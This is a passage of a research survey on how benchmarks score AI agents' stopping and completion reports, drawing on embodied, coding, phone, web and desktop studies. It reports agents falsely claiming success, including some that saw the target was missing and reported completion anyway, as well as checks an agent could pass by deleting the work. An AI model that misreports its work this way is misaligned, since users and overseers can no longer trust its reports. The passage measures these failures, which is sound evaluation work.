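Some other tests at the time ended a run automatically once the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, objected that an agent could pass such a test by stumbling on the goal without recognizing it. They recommended adding a DONE action and scoring the agent on where it is when it uses that action, even if it was in a better position earlier. Navigation challenges in 2020 did this, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes.

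Stopping is still a large part of the problem. In *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026), the navigation model succeeds in 53.3% of runs on average but comes within range of the goal at some point in 62.2%. When an oracle decided when to stop, one trained version's success rate rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. That 18.9-point gain is about twice the 8.9-point gap between reaching the goal and succeeding, presumably because the oracle also kept the agent going when it would have quit too early. If so, overshooting and early stopping each lower this agent's success rate by roughly ten points.

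How often each failure occurs varies by system. In *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), the agent stopped at the wrong place in 17.7% of 1,800 runs, on average 11 metres from the goal, and passed the goal without stopping in 9.6%. One comparison agent in *Structure over Reasoning* (2026) got within range of the goal in 79% of runs but stopped there in almost none.

### Two scores for each run

A bare stop shows that the agent has finished, but not what it believes it has achieved. In VIGIL, the agent therefore has to end each run with a report that includes a status: success, fail, unsafe, invalid, on, off, open or closed. The simulator compares this with the true state of the house, which the agent can't access. *Done, But Not Sure*, the paper that introduces VIGIL, defines two scores:

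W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, otherwise 0

B = 1 if W = 1 and the run ends with a matching report, otherwise 0

World-state completion is the average of W over all runs, and benchmark success is the average of B. The gap between the two averages, W − B, is the share of runs in which the agent achieved the goal but didn't report it correctly. Unlike the oracle rule in navigation, W generally depends on the final state, so an agent that turns a lamp on and then off again gets 0.

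Two labels describe reporting failures. "False report" means that the reported status contradicts the true state, and "no report" means that the agent used up its steps without reporting. An agent that reports failure on a task it didn't complete gets neither label, but it still scores 0 on B, the same as an agent that falsely claims success.

The benchmark has 1,000 episodes, split equally among eight task families. Four families test simple skills within 5 to 20 steps: clicking on a named object, approaching one, finding one that is out of view, and reporting whether one is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine such skills over 25 to 40 steps, for example by asking the agent to find a fridge and open it, or to move an obstacle first. At each step, the agent gets one first-person image and a text history of up to 20 turns. It isn't told whether its last action worked.

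### Equal work, unequal reports

The main comparison covers 20 models. The table shows five of the ten that the VIGIL researchers examined most closely.

| Model | W | B | Gap (points) | Achieved goals with no report | Undone tasks that ended in a report | False reports, share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 4 of 577 | 57.4% | 24.6% |
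| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 17 of 404 | 61.1% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 201 of 399 | 14.1% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 4 of 292 | 85.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 15 of 252 | 91.7% | 69.9% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved almost the same number of goals, but Doubao's benchmark success was more than twice as high. InternVL did not report 201 of the 399 goals it achieved. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house, much as SeeAct kept tapping on phones. It rarely reported success late. When any of the ten models reported correctly, it did so on average within two steps of first reaching the goal.

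The researchers also recalculated B as if every run had ended with a report of "success". That would have raised InternVL's score from 17.4% to 29.1% but lowered the scores of eight of the ten models. A prompt that pushes an agent to report sooner might therefore help InternVL and do little for the others.

Doubao has a higher B than InternVL, but its success claims are less reliable. On tasks other than those that ask for an object's state, Doubao made about 271 correct claims of success and 353 false ones, a claim precision of 43%. InternVL made about 105 correct claims and 49 false ones, a precision of 68%. InternVL is the better choice for someone who will act on every success message, but Doubao is better for someone who needs to hear about finished work.

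### What counts as a false report

GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. The mix of mistakes differed more than the rates did. Of Claude's 699 false reports, 650 claimed success on a task it had not completed, compared with 302 of GPT-5.4's 540.

The scoring rules imply that close to 200 of GPT-5.4's other false reports used a label such as "open" or "closed" for an undone task, when only a status such as "fail" would have matched. An agent that failed to open a fridge and reported "closed" would be right about the fridge, but VIGIL would count the report as false. The format can matter a lot. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small robotics model, had a W of 94.4% on the tasks that ask for an object's state but a B of zero, because it never used the required labels.

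GPT-5.4 also honestly reported failure 108 times, compared with 13 for Claude. These counts are each model's total reports minus its correct and false ones. Honest reports of failure earn no credit under B.

Most false claims of success came before the agent had made any measurable progress. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims came at zero progress, with GPT-5.4 at 72% and Claude at 88%. At zero progress, the agent had not moved closer to the target, changed anything relevant or met any other part of the goal. Some of these agents may still have tried, since clicking on the wrong object also earns no progress. VIGIL suggests that the models either misjudge the state or report success by default to end the task, but its data can't show which.

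A test of software agents in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) offers some evidence that misperception isn't the only cause of false completion reports. In six of 21 such reports, the agent had checked the target, found nothing there and reported completion anyway.

### Why a small gap can mislead

The gap counts only goals that the agent achieved but didn't report correctly, so it can never be larger than W. Claude's gap of 4.1 points looks almost as good as Gemini's 1.3, although Claude made nearly three times as many false reports. On the tasks that required finding an object and then operating it, Claude's gap was zero because it achieved no goals.

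An agent that claims success at the end of every run also has a gap of zero, except on tasks that ask for an object's state. If it completes a quarter of its tasks, W and B are both 25%, and the other 75% of its runs end in false claims.

Dividing the gap by W corrects for how many goals the agent achieved. By that measure, Claude failed to correctly report 16% of the goals it achieved, compared with 2% for Gemini and 56% for InternVL. But this measure ignores reports on undone tasks, where most of Claude's errors occur, so the gap means little without the false-report rate.

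### Telling agents when an action fails

Agents may report badly because they get stuck and run out of steps, or because they can't tell that an action failed. To test these explanations, VIGIL added two yes-or-no signals after each action, one for whether the agent had tried to touch something too far away and one for whether something had blocked its path. Neither signal revealed whether the task was complete.

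This fixed much of the problem for some models. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it correctly reported nearly all of the extra goals it achieved. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in B (12.1 points) than in W (8.0), as the share of its runs without a report fell by 17.6 points. InternVL ran into obstacles much less often, but its B rose by only 1.5 points and its rate of missing reports hardly changed.

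Claude Sonnet 4's results are the hardest to interpret. Its false reports fell by 23.0 points, its missing reports rose by 8.5, and B rose by only 0.9. The average run grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps, while W rose by 2.7 points. The signals seem to have made Claude slower to claim success without making it much better at the tasks.

The VIGIL researchers describe this as a shift from false reports to missing ones, but that explains only part of the drop:

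23.0 − 8.5 − 0.9 = 13.6 points

These remaining runs must have ended either with an honest report of failure or after too many invalid actions. If many ended with honest reports, the signals helped the user more than the gain in B suggests, because the agent reported failures that it would otherwise have called successes. The published changes don't show how many runs ended with honest reports.

### Using the method on computers

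A computer-use benchmark could adopt this protocol with few additions. It would need to require a closing report that marks the task as finished, unfinished or impossible, and to check the final state even when the agent never reports. When a task involves finding information, the report would also need to contain the answer in a format that a program can check. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated phone benchmark, already has agents enter such answers in a form with typed fields.

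The benchmark would also have to hide its pass/fail result from the agent. *ComponentBench* displays a success banner as soon as the agent reaches the right state, so its pass rates don't measure whether the agent could have recognized success unaided. Ordinary error messages and page changes should stay, since agents see them in real use.

The state checker has to be reliable as well. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 57 runs that OSWorld had marked as failures and found that 17.5% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected a valid solution. Checkers can also be too lenient. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 checks in their own released software that an agent could pass by deleting the work being checked.

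*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar protocol on 28 Windows workflows, many of them in medical and business software. It sorts runs by whether the agent reported success and whether the machine ended in an acceptable state. This also catches failed runs that damaged a record, which W and B would miss. In one run, the agent added a new patient and reported success but had saved the wrong insurance number.

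The LegacyWorld results are a reason not to assume that VIGIL's model profiles carry over to computers. With instructions written by experts, GPT-5.4 completed one of the 28 workflows, failed the other 27 without leaving unwanted changes, and never falsely claimed success. In VIGIL, it made false reports in more than half of its runs. Inability to use the interface probably doesn't fully explain the LegacyWorld failures, since GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% of *ComponentBench*'s short tasks from screenshots alone. The LegacyWorld harness gives agents an explicit way to stop safely, which may have encouraged GPT-5.4 to give up. But LegacyWorld also counts timeouts as harmless failures, so we can't tell from that category how often GPT-5.4 honestly reported failure.

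InternVL's tendency to continue past the goal may not transfer to phone tasks either. On MobileGym's 256 test tasks, nine agents falsely claimed completion in 15.9% to 39.6% of runs, but reached the goal and then ran out of steps in at most 0.9%. InternVL wasn't among them, so it might still continue past the goal on a phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested on both benchmarks, made many false claims on each and rarely finished a task without reporting it.

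VIGIL's absolute rates are the least likely to carry over, because its agents have to judge distances and navigate around furniture, and they get less feedback than most software provides. The researchers also caution that requiring a report may bring out errors that a simple stop button would leave hidden. The reporting patterns seem stable within VIGIL. When the researchers removed two prompt warnings against claiming success too easily, B changed by at most 4.8 points in any of the 20 open-weight configurations they retested. They didn't run this test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.

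## Coding agents that keep working after their tests pass

Researchers have to check an agent's work after every step to learn how long it kept going after finishing the task and whether the extra work helped. The final state and the agent's closing report don't show either. These checks are easiest with coding agents, which type commands in a terminal to produce a patch, a set of changes to a program's source files. A researcher can rerun the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the program, pause after any of them and test the patch as it stood at that point.

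Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code, and it can run the project's tests. Its patch counts as correct if it passes a separate set of hidden tests.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) scored intermediate patches in about 6,000 runs by eight open models. They ran their main model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, in two harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only type shell commands. SWE-agent adds a file viewer, an editor and a review step before submission.

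### Replaying, scoring and pricing a run

For each recorded run, the software restores the original code and reruns the agent's commands in order, without calling the model. It saves the patch after every command and runs the hidden tests on each distinct patch. The agent never receives these results.

The software also calculates the cost of the run up to each command k, adding up the tokens (small chunks of text) that the model has read and written so far:

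cost_k = new input + c × cached input + p × output

Cached input is text that the server has already processed for an earlier request, so it is cheaper. The main results use c = 0.1 and p = 4, so an output token costs as much as four new input tokens.

Researchers can then test stopping rules on the recordings, because a rule that only ends the run doesn't affect what the agent did before that point. Each recording contains the patch the agent would have submitted and the cost up to then. Yang and colleagues mainly study two rules. One submits the patch the first time the project's tests pass. The other waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch.

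Comparing a stopping rule with the full version of the same run also removes most of the random variation between runs. Detecting a two-point change in success takes 56 tasks this way, instead of the 1,184 needed with separate runs. The method can't evaluate a new prompt or a retrained model, because either would change what the agent does before it stops.

### What stopping earlier is worth

Yang and colleagues define the utility of a run as

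U = λQ − cost

where Q is 1 if the submitted patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, and λ is the value of a solved task in the same units as the cost. Stopping early can never raise the cost, so the open question is what it does to Q. Averaged over all runs, the change in success is

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of those runs in which the patch would later have changed. The last factor, δ, is the net repair per change. Among the patches that would have changed, it is the share that later work would have fixed minus the share it would have broken.

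Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and solves 60 tasks. The rule stops 50 of the runs, so r = 0.5. In 10 of those 50 the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, so u = 0.2. Three of the changes would have fixed a wrong patch, one would have broken a correct patch, and six would have made no difference, so δ = (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. Then

ΔQ = −0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.02

and the agent solves 58 tasks instead of 60. If the rule also saves 20% of the cost, it pays off as long as a solved task is worth less than ten average runs, because 0.20/0.02 = 10.

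Anyone can measure r, u and the saving from an agent's ordinary logs, but measuring δ requires the hidden tests. The utility gives a wrong patch a Q of 0 whether the agent submits it as finished or admits that it failed, so it penalizes running too long but not misleading the user.

### What happened after the tests passed

In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B got its tests to pass in 60% of runs. In those runs, it then ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost. Most of these commands ran further tests, wrote new test scripts or cleaned up. In 80–87% of these runs, the agent submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, the same model ran about 50 more commands after its tests first passed, which made up 66% of the cost.

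Over 386 runs, SWE-agent's work after its tests first passed turned 24 wrong patches into correct ones and three correct patches into wrong ones. Stopping when the tests first passed would have left 21 fewer correct patches, lowering the success rate by 5.4 percentage points.

The next table shows the decomposition for the rule that requires two passes. The first column of figures is r × u, calculated from the other two columns.

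| Agent | Stopped runs whose patch would have changed, as a share of all runs | Net repair per change | Change in success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | about 35% | 0.08 | −2.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | about 4% | 0.07 | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | about 5% | −0.18 | +0.9 points |

A change was worth about the same in both harnesses, but SWE-agent made far more changes. Stopping there cut the cost by 54.2% but lost more successes.

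For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping earlier raised success slightly and cut the cost by 13.5%. The evidence is thin because the patch changed in only about 5% of the 229 runs, or 11 or 12 runs, and the gain in success amounts to about two runs.

The loss of 0.3 points for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent is probably an underestimate, because Yang and colleagues used nearly half of those runs to design the rule. In 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lost 1.0 point. They had decided in advance to call quality preserved only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than two points. It did not, so the rule clearly saves money but may lose more successes than they were willing to accept.

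An earlier scoring of the same runs showed no loss and passed this test, but it left out changes that the agent had staged in git, the version-control program, and so counted some finished patches as empty. This error made running to the end look worse than it was.

Passing tests are also weak evidence that the patch is right. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs that the rules stopped, which would make those runs false completions. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs that passed their own tests did so with a wrong patch, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. At least for this agent, most of these false completions would therefore not be premature in the strict sense, because it would have submitted a wrong patch anyway.

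Three of the model families, Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, hardly ever triggered the rule. They got the project's tests to pass in at most 6% of runs, partly because some of them tended to check their work with their own scripts instead.

### How much of the work comes after the solution

*Termination Lag* counts the steps an agent takes after its first patch that passes the hidden tests. The agent cannot tell when it has reached this point, whereas it can see the result of a test it runs itself. The paper covers five models, including two commercial ones. In the main experiments, with two open models, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after that point. Of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and worked for another 10 steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for six.

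Agents spent about half to two thirds of these steps on verification. At least some of this checking was justified, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests needs some evidence that its patch works before it submits. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and left the task unsolved.

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the same patch as the project's developers and then destroyed it. All five patches passed when the researchers resubmitted them. Picking the right version to keep is harder without the developers' patch for comparison. When Yang and colleagues kept the last patch that had passed the agent's own tests, success in their 386 new runs rose by only 0.3 points.

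With perfect hindsight, stopping Qwen3.6-27B at the best moment would save 75% of its cost in mini-SWE-agent. Of those 75 percentage points, 39 come from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, and 36 come from abandoning runs that never succeed.

A hopeless run is hard to recognize, but researchers can measure when it becomes hopeless by restarting the agent from intermediate points and counting how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 47 failed runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Every run had a point after which the chance of success was, with 95% confidence, below 15%. The method took an average of 331 restarts per run. Reading the transcript is a poor substitute. When four leading models tried to name the step where each run first went wrong, only 7 of 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell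 most.

Monitors that predict failure have so far saved little on these tasks. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a small model to end runs that are likely to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the model kept 99% of the successes and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that such a monitor may only be recognizing difficult tasks. In that case, it would be cheaper not to start those tasks.

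### Teaching an agent to stop

Asking Qwen3.6-27B whether it had finished rarely got it to stop. The researchers asked it 439 times, each time at the first passing test, and it agreed to submit only 6–7% of the time. Usually it gave no answer and kept checking. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by 8.4%.

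Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues took the model's own runs on 115 tasks and cut them where the tests had passed twice on the same patch. They trained the model to submit at those 215 points and to continue as it originally had at 896 earlier points, then tested it on 256 other tasks with no external rule. On average over six repetitions of the training, the fine-tuned model cost 30.0% less to run and its success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points.

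Training on the same runs without stop examples saved nothing. The position of the stop examples was also crucial. When the researchers placed them at random commands, the model gave up almost everywhere and solved 2.2% of tasks. So the model had to learn what evidence justifies stopping, not just to stop more often.

The saving was between 28% and 33% in all six repetitions, but the change in success ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points. Even the same trained model gained 1.6 points in its first evaluation and lost 3.7 in its second. A researcher who had trained and tested it only once could have reported that stopping earlier improved the patches.

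Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried something similar with a computer-use agent built on Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model. They used copies of five websites, including the freelance marketplace Fiverr. On the Fiverr copy, the agent sometimes placed the correct order and then kept going until it had placed another.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged from the screenshot whether the task was complete and what the agent should do next. Training on these judgements raised the rate at which the agent chose its "done" action on completed-order screens from 0% to 97%. Rewards alone had no effect because the untrained agent never chose "done" on those screens, so there was nothing to reinforce until it had imitated the second model's examples.

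The 97% score is evidence that the agent learned the action, but not that it learned when to use it. Stopping was correct on every test screen, so an agent that always stopped would have scored 100%. After training on only eight examples, the agent did stop on some unfinished tasks. Sahu and Pandey suggest letting it stop only when the second model agrees, though they tested that model's accuracy on very few screens.

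The trained and untrained agents each succeeded in two of five complete Fiverr runs. The untrained agent never ran too long in this test, so the new skill had nothing to correct.

Sahu and Pandey also warn against trusting single training runs. In an earlier draft, they concluded that training could not teach the agent to click a particular filter, because the agent failed on all 14 test screens. When they repeated the training five times, the success rate on new screens ranged from 0% to 86%. They estimate that with this much variation, a single run would make a true 7.7-point improvement look like a loss 33–44% of the time. Learning to say "done" also varied, but less than learning to click. Across three new batches of training data, the rate averaged 79%.

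### Two ways of failing to finish a library

Agents can also stop too soon on long coding tasks. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to write 104 complete Python libraries from written descriptions, with no limit on the number of turns. It counts a run as an early stop if the agent calls its "finish" tool within 100 turns, and as a non-finish if the agent never calls the tool.

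| Model | Early stop | Non-finish | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 |

GPT-5's runs were among the shortest, even though its 84.5% looks like a tendency to run too long. It usually stopped partway and waited for the user, for example after asking whether to proceed, but nobody was there to answer. Most of these runs ended prematurely, without a claim that the work was finished. Some of the questions might have been reasonable with a user present. Qwen3-Thinking more often declared the work finished, and its user would have had no obvious reason to doubt that claim.

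The early-stop rate depends only on the number of turns, so a low rate is little evidence that the agent's claims are true. Claude Sonnet 4 called "finish" in about 102 of the 104 tasks and never did so within 100 turns. Only five of its libraries passed all the tests. At least 97 of its completion claims were false by the strict standard used for other benchmarks, although many of those libraries passed some of their tests. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

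### Why replay is harder on websites and desktops

Even terminal runs don't always replay exactly. Yang and colleagues recovered the recorded final patch in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but this check could miss differences in earlier steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues compared the output and the changed files after every command, and could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs because the others printed values that changed each time.

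Applications with accounts and databases add more hidden state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in login tokens, but in four cases the database differed even though the printed output and test results were the same.

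On a desktop, a replay also has to restore open windows, browser tabs, cookies, the clipboard and network connections (Huang, Asch and colleagues, *TClone*, 2026). Saving the whole virtual machine captures most of this, but not always all of it. *OS-Wizard* (2026) ran the desktop without one virtual graphics card because it couldn't reliably restore the card's state.

A snapshot of the user's machine also leaves out everything on other people's servers. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for rolling agents back to earlier states, cannot undo a write to a remote database. In the address example, restoring the browser would bring back the old page, but the shop would still have the new address. If the task were to place an order, replaying the clicks could place a second one.

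Live sites also change between visits. *OpenWebRL* (2026) lists new layouts, pop-ups, redirects and defences against automated visitors among the causes. *Weblica* (2026) avoids some of these changes by recording a site's responses and playing them back. It first has to filter out timestamps and session tokens, because a request with a new token doesn't match the recorded one. *WebOperator* (2025) replays actions in a separate tab and compares each page with a saved copy before it accepts the result.

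A benchmark that controls its own websites can avoid replaying the agent's actions by checking the state during the original run. Sahu and Pandey's copies of websites already keep a timestamped log of every change to the database. For many tasks, an evaluator could tell from such a log alone when the agent first succeeded, how many steps it took afterwards and whether it undid its own work. An evaluator has no access to a live shop's database and would have to open the address book after every step, which could disturb the run.

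## The measured rates side by side

Studies divide stopping errors by different totals, which can make the same agent look careless or fairly reliable. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues ran on OSWorld falsely claimed completion 64 times, which is 90% of its 71 failures, 19% of its 331 completion claims and 18% of its 361 runs.

Each percentage measures something different. The rate per run is the chance that a user who hands over a task gets a false success message. The rate per claim is the chance that a success message is false. The rate per failure is the chance that, when the agent fails, it reports success.

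The three are linked. Let s be the share of runs that succeed, f the share of failed runs that end in a claim, and g the share of successful runs that end in a claim. Then:

false completions per failure = f

false completions per run = f(1 − s)

false completions per claim = f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + gs)

For this agent, s = 0.803, f = 0.901 and g = 0.921. If a better model solved 90% of the tasks with the same f and g, the rate per run would fall to 9% and the rate per claim to 10%, but the rate per failure would stay at 90%. The small model OpenCUA-7B, which *CANDID* tested on the same tasks, also claimed completion in 90% of its failures. But it failed far more often, so it made false claims in 67% of its runs.

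### Phone, web and desktop results

The table converts the published counts to percentages. A failure here means a wrong final state, so being overdue doesn't by itself make a run a failure, even if the benchmark scored it as one. "Not reported" means the study gives no figure in a comparable form. Few studies identify loops directly, so the last column mostly gives the share of runs that reached the step limit unfinished. That share includes runs that were progressing slowly and misses runs in which the agent looped for a while and then claimed success.

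| System and date | Runs | Step budget | False completions per run | Per claim | Per failure | Overdue runs | Futile continuation (unfinished at the limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone: M3A, SPA-Bench, 2024 | 150 | about 2× human | 21% | 24% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| Phone: SeeAct, SPA-Bench, 2024 | 150 | about 2× human | 2% | 10% | 3% | 21% | 56% |
| Phone: UI-TARS, MobileBench-OL, 2026 | 310 | 3× human | 18% | 28% | 40% | 7% | 27% |
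| Phone: UI-TARS-1.5, MobileBench-OL, 2026 | 310 | 3× human | 17% | 22% | 47% | 2% | 19% |
| Web: GPT 5.5 agent, WebArena-Lite audit, 2026 | 102 failures | 25 | not reported | not reported | not reported (24% began with an early stop) | none in 40 traced failures | 56% of failures looped or ran out of steps |
| Web: 4-billion-parameter model, BrowserForge, 2026 | 100 | 30 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 71% looped, 8% ran out while progressing |
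| Desktop: Kumar and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus, 2026 | 361 | 100 | 18% | 19% | 90% | at most 1% | 2% |
| Desktop: UI-TARS-1.5-7B, same study | 361 | 100 | 33% | 55% | 48% | 4% | 37% |
| Desktop: VLAA-GUI with Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 361 | 100 | 25% | 27% | 92% | not reported | not reported (2.1% of steps in loops) |
| Desktop: VLAA-GUI with Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | 361 | 100 | 28% | 30% | 86% | not reported | not reported (2.8% of steps in loops) |
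| Desktop: OpenCUA-7B, CANDID, 2026 | 361 | 100 | 67% | at least 72% | 90% | not reported | at most 5% |
| Desktop: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, CANDID, 2026 | 361 | 50 | 27% | at least 43% | 42% | not reported | at most 37% |
| **Not computer use:** Claude Sonnet 4, VIGIL's simulated houses, 2026 | 1,000 | 5 to 40 | 65% | at least 75% | 87% | 2% | at most 6% |
| **Not computer use:** Qwen3.6-27B, coding in mini-SWE-agent, 2026 | part of about 6,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 18 commands after the tests first pass | not reported |

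The VLAA-GUI rows are for the version with the completion check and loop breaker, and the CANDID rows are for the versions with neither. The VIGIL row includes false claims of success but not other false labels.

The overdue column has the most gaps on the desktop, partly because OSWorld's scoring gives researchers no reason to look for such runs.

### Right state, no claim

OSWorld can give full credit to a run that reaches the right state but never claims completion. However, according to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, a run on an ordinary task scores 0 if the agent's last action is FAIL, whatever the state of the machine. An agent that saves the delivery address and then declares the task impossible therefore scores 0.

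OSWorld gives credit for a correct final state even if the agent never claims to have finished, so its success rate includes runs that should have ended sooner. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113 tasks, but 15 of those runs continued until the step limit. If OSWorld required a completion claim on ordinary tasks, the agent's success rate would fall from 31% to about 27%. The stronger agent in the same study would lose at most three of its 290 successes, so the gap between them would widen slightly.

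In WebArena, whether a run that never stops on its own can pass depends on the task. The checks cover the agent's answer, the web address and the content of the site. A task that asks for information requires a submitted answer, so an agent that finds the right page but never answers fails, just like one that never finds it. A task that asks for a change to the site can still pass if the official script ends the run at the step limit, because the check can find the change on the site. WebArena's success rate can therefore include overdue runs among both the successes and the failures without identifying them. The script can also end a run after too many identical actions, which stops loops before they reach the step limit.

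*AndroidWorld* (2024), a phone benchmark with 116 tasks, gives each task a function that checks success from the state of the device. If the program that calls this function also requires the agent to declare that it is done, overdue runs would be grouped with ordinary failures. Otherwise, they would count as successes. Since November 2024, AndroidWorld has allowed about twice the average number of steps a person takes, much like SPA-Bench.

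WindowsAgentArena adapts OSWorld's framework to Windows, so it probably scores such runs the same way. MobileBench-OL avoids both problems by marking an overdue run as failed but labelling it separately.

### When the checker is wrong

In a measured false completion, the agent claims success but the benchmark's checker marks the task as failed, and sometimes the agent is right. The July 2026 audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* covers 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The verdict was wrong in 23 of them, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of the 23, the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven, the task was broken.

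| Benchmark | Failures audited | Checker rejected a valid result | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (web) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software in a browser) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

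A benchmark that rejects valid results can count correct stops as false completions, as on SPA-Bench. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

Broken tasks also inflate the rate. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information. A claim of success on this task is false, but more steps could not have made it true. If OSWorld lists such a task as feasible, an agent that honestly declares it impossible also scores 0.

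If OSWorld's checker rejected a valid result in 8 of every 57 failures, about ten of the 71 failures by Kumar and colleagues' agent were actually successes. If the agent claimed completion in all ten, this rough estimate would lower its false completions from 64 to 54, or from 19% to 16% of its claims. The share of failures that the agent claimed as completed would hardly change, going from 90% (64 of 71) to 89% (54 of 61).

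The audited share may not apply to this agent, however, because the same checker distorts the failure statistics of strong agents more. Suppose a checker rejects 3% of correct results. If an agent actually completes 30 of 100 tasks, about one of its 71 recorded failures is the checker's mistake. If it completes 85, the checker's mistakes make up about one in seven of its 18 recorded failures.

The 15.3% is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts that each labeller considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit also included only recorded failures, so it could not find runs the checker had wrongly passed. Those mistakes would make false completions look rarer than they are.

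*VeriCUA* (2026) offers a second check by using an agent to explore the evidence for and against success. On 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena, its verdict differed from the official label 81 times. Some of those verdicts may be wrong. But in a live OSWorld test, it passed 28 runs that the official checker had marked as failures, and the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

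### Steps that the task did not need

OSWorld's success rates are also a poor measure of how many steps an agent wasted. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote a human solution to each of the 369 tasks and compared 16 agents with those solutions. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best one completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency.

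These figures do not belong in the overdue column, because the extra steps include detours on the way to the goal as well as steps taken after reaching it. One example counted as a completed task may be an overdue run. The agent set up a restricted user account in a run of exactly 50 steps, the maximum allowed, and could have finished the setup on the last step or much earlier.

Extra steps at the end of a run also tend to be the slowest. In the agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, each request to the model included the history of all previous steps, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one. One 50-step run took more than 40 minutes.

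The agents in that comparison are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can also waste steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long desktop tasks into an average of nine subgoals each and labelled which subgoal each step served. Even on tasks where it completed every subgoal, Claude Opus 5 occasionally took steps that served none of them, sometimes more than 50. Some of those steps may have come before it completed the last subgoal, so they are not all necessarily cases of running too long.

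Their method could distinguish stopping too early from running too long. The best automatic judge they tested scored 94.3 out of 100 (a form of F1) at recognizing when a step completes a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6. A researcher could use it to find the step that completed the last subgoal and count the steps after it. The judge was much worse than humans at recognizing infeasible subgoals, scoring 61.9 to their 91.6, so it would be less useful for deciding whether an agent gave up too early.

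### OSWorld 2.0

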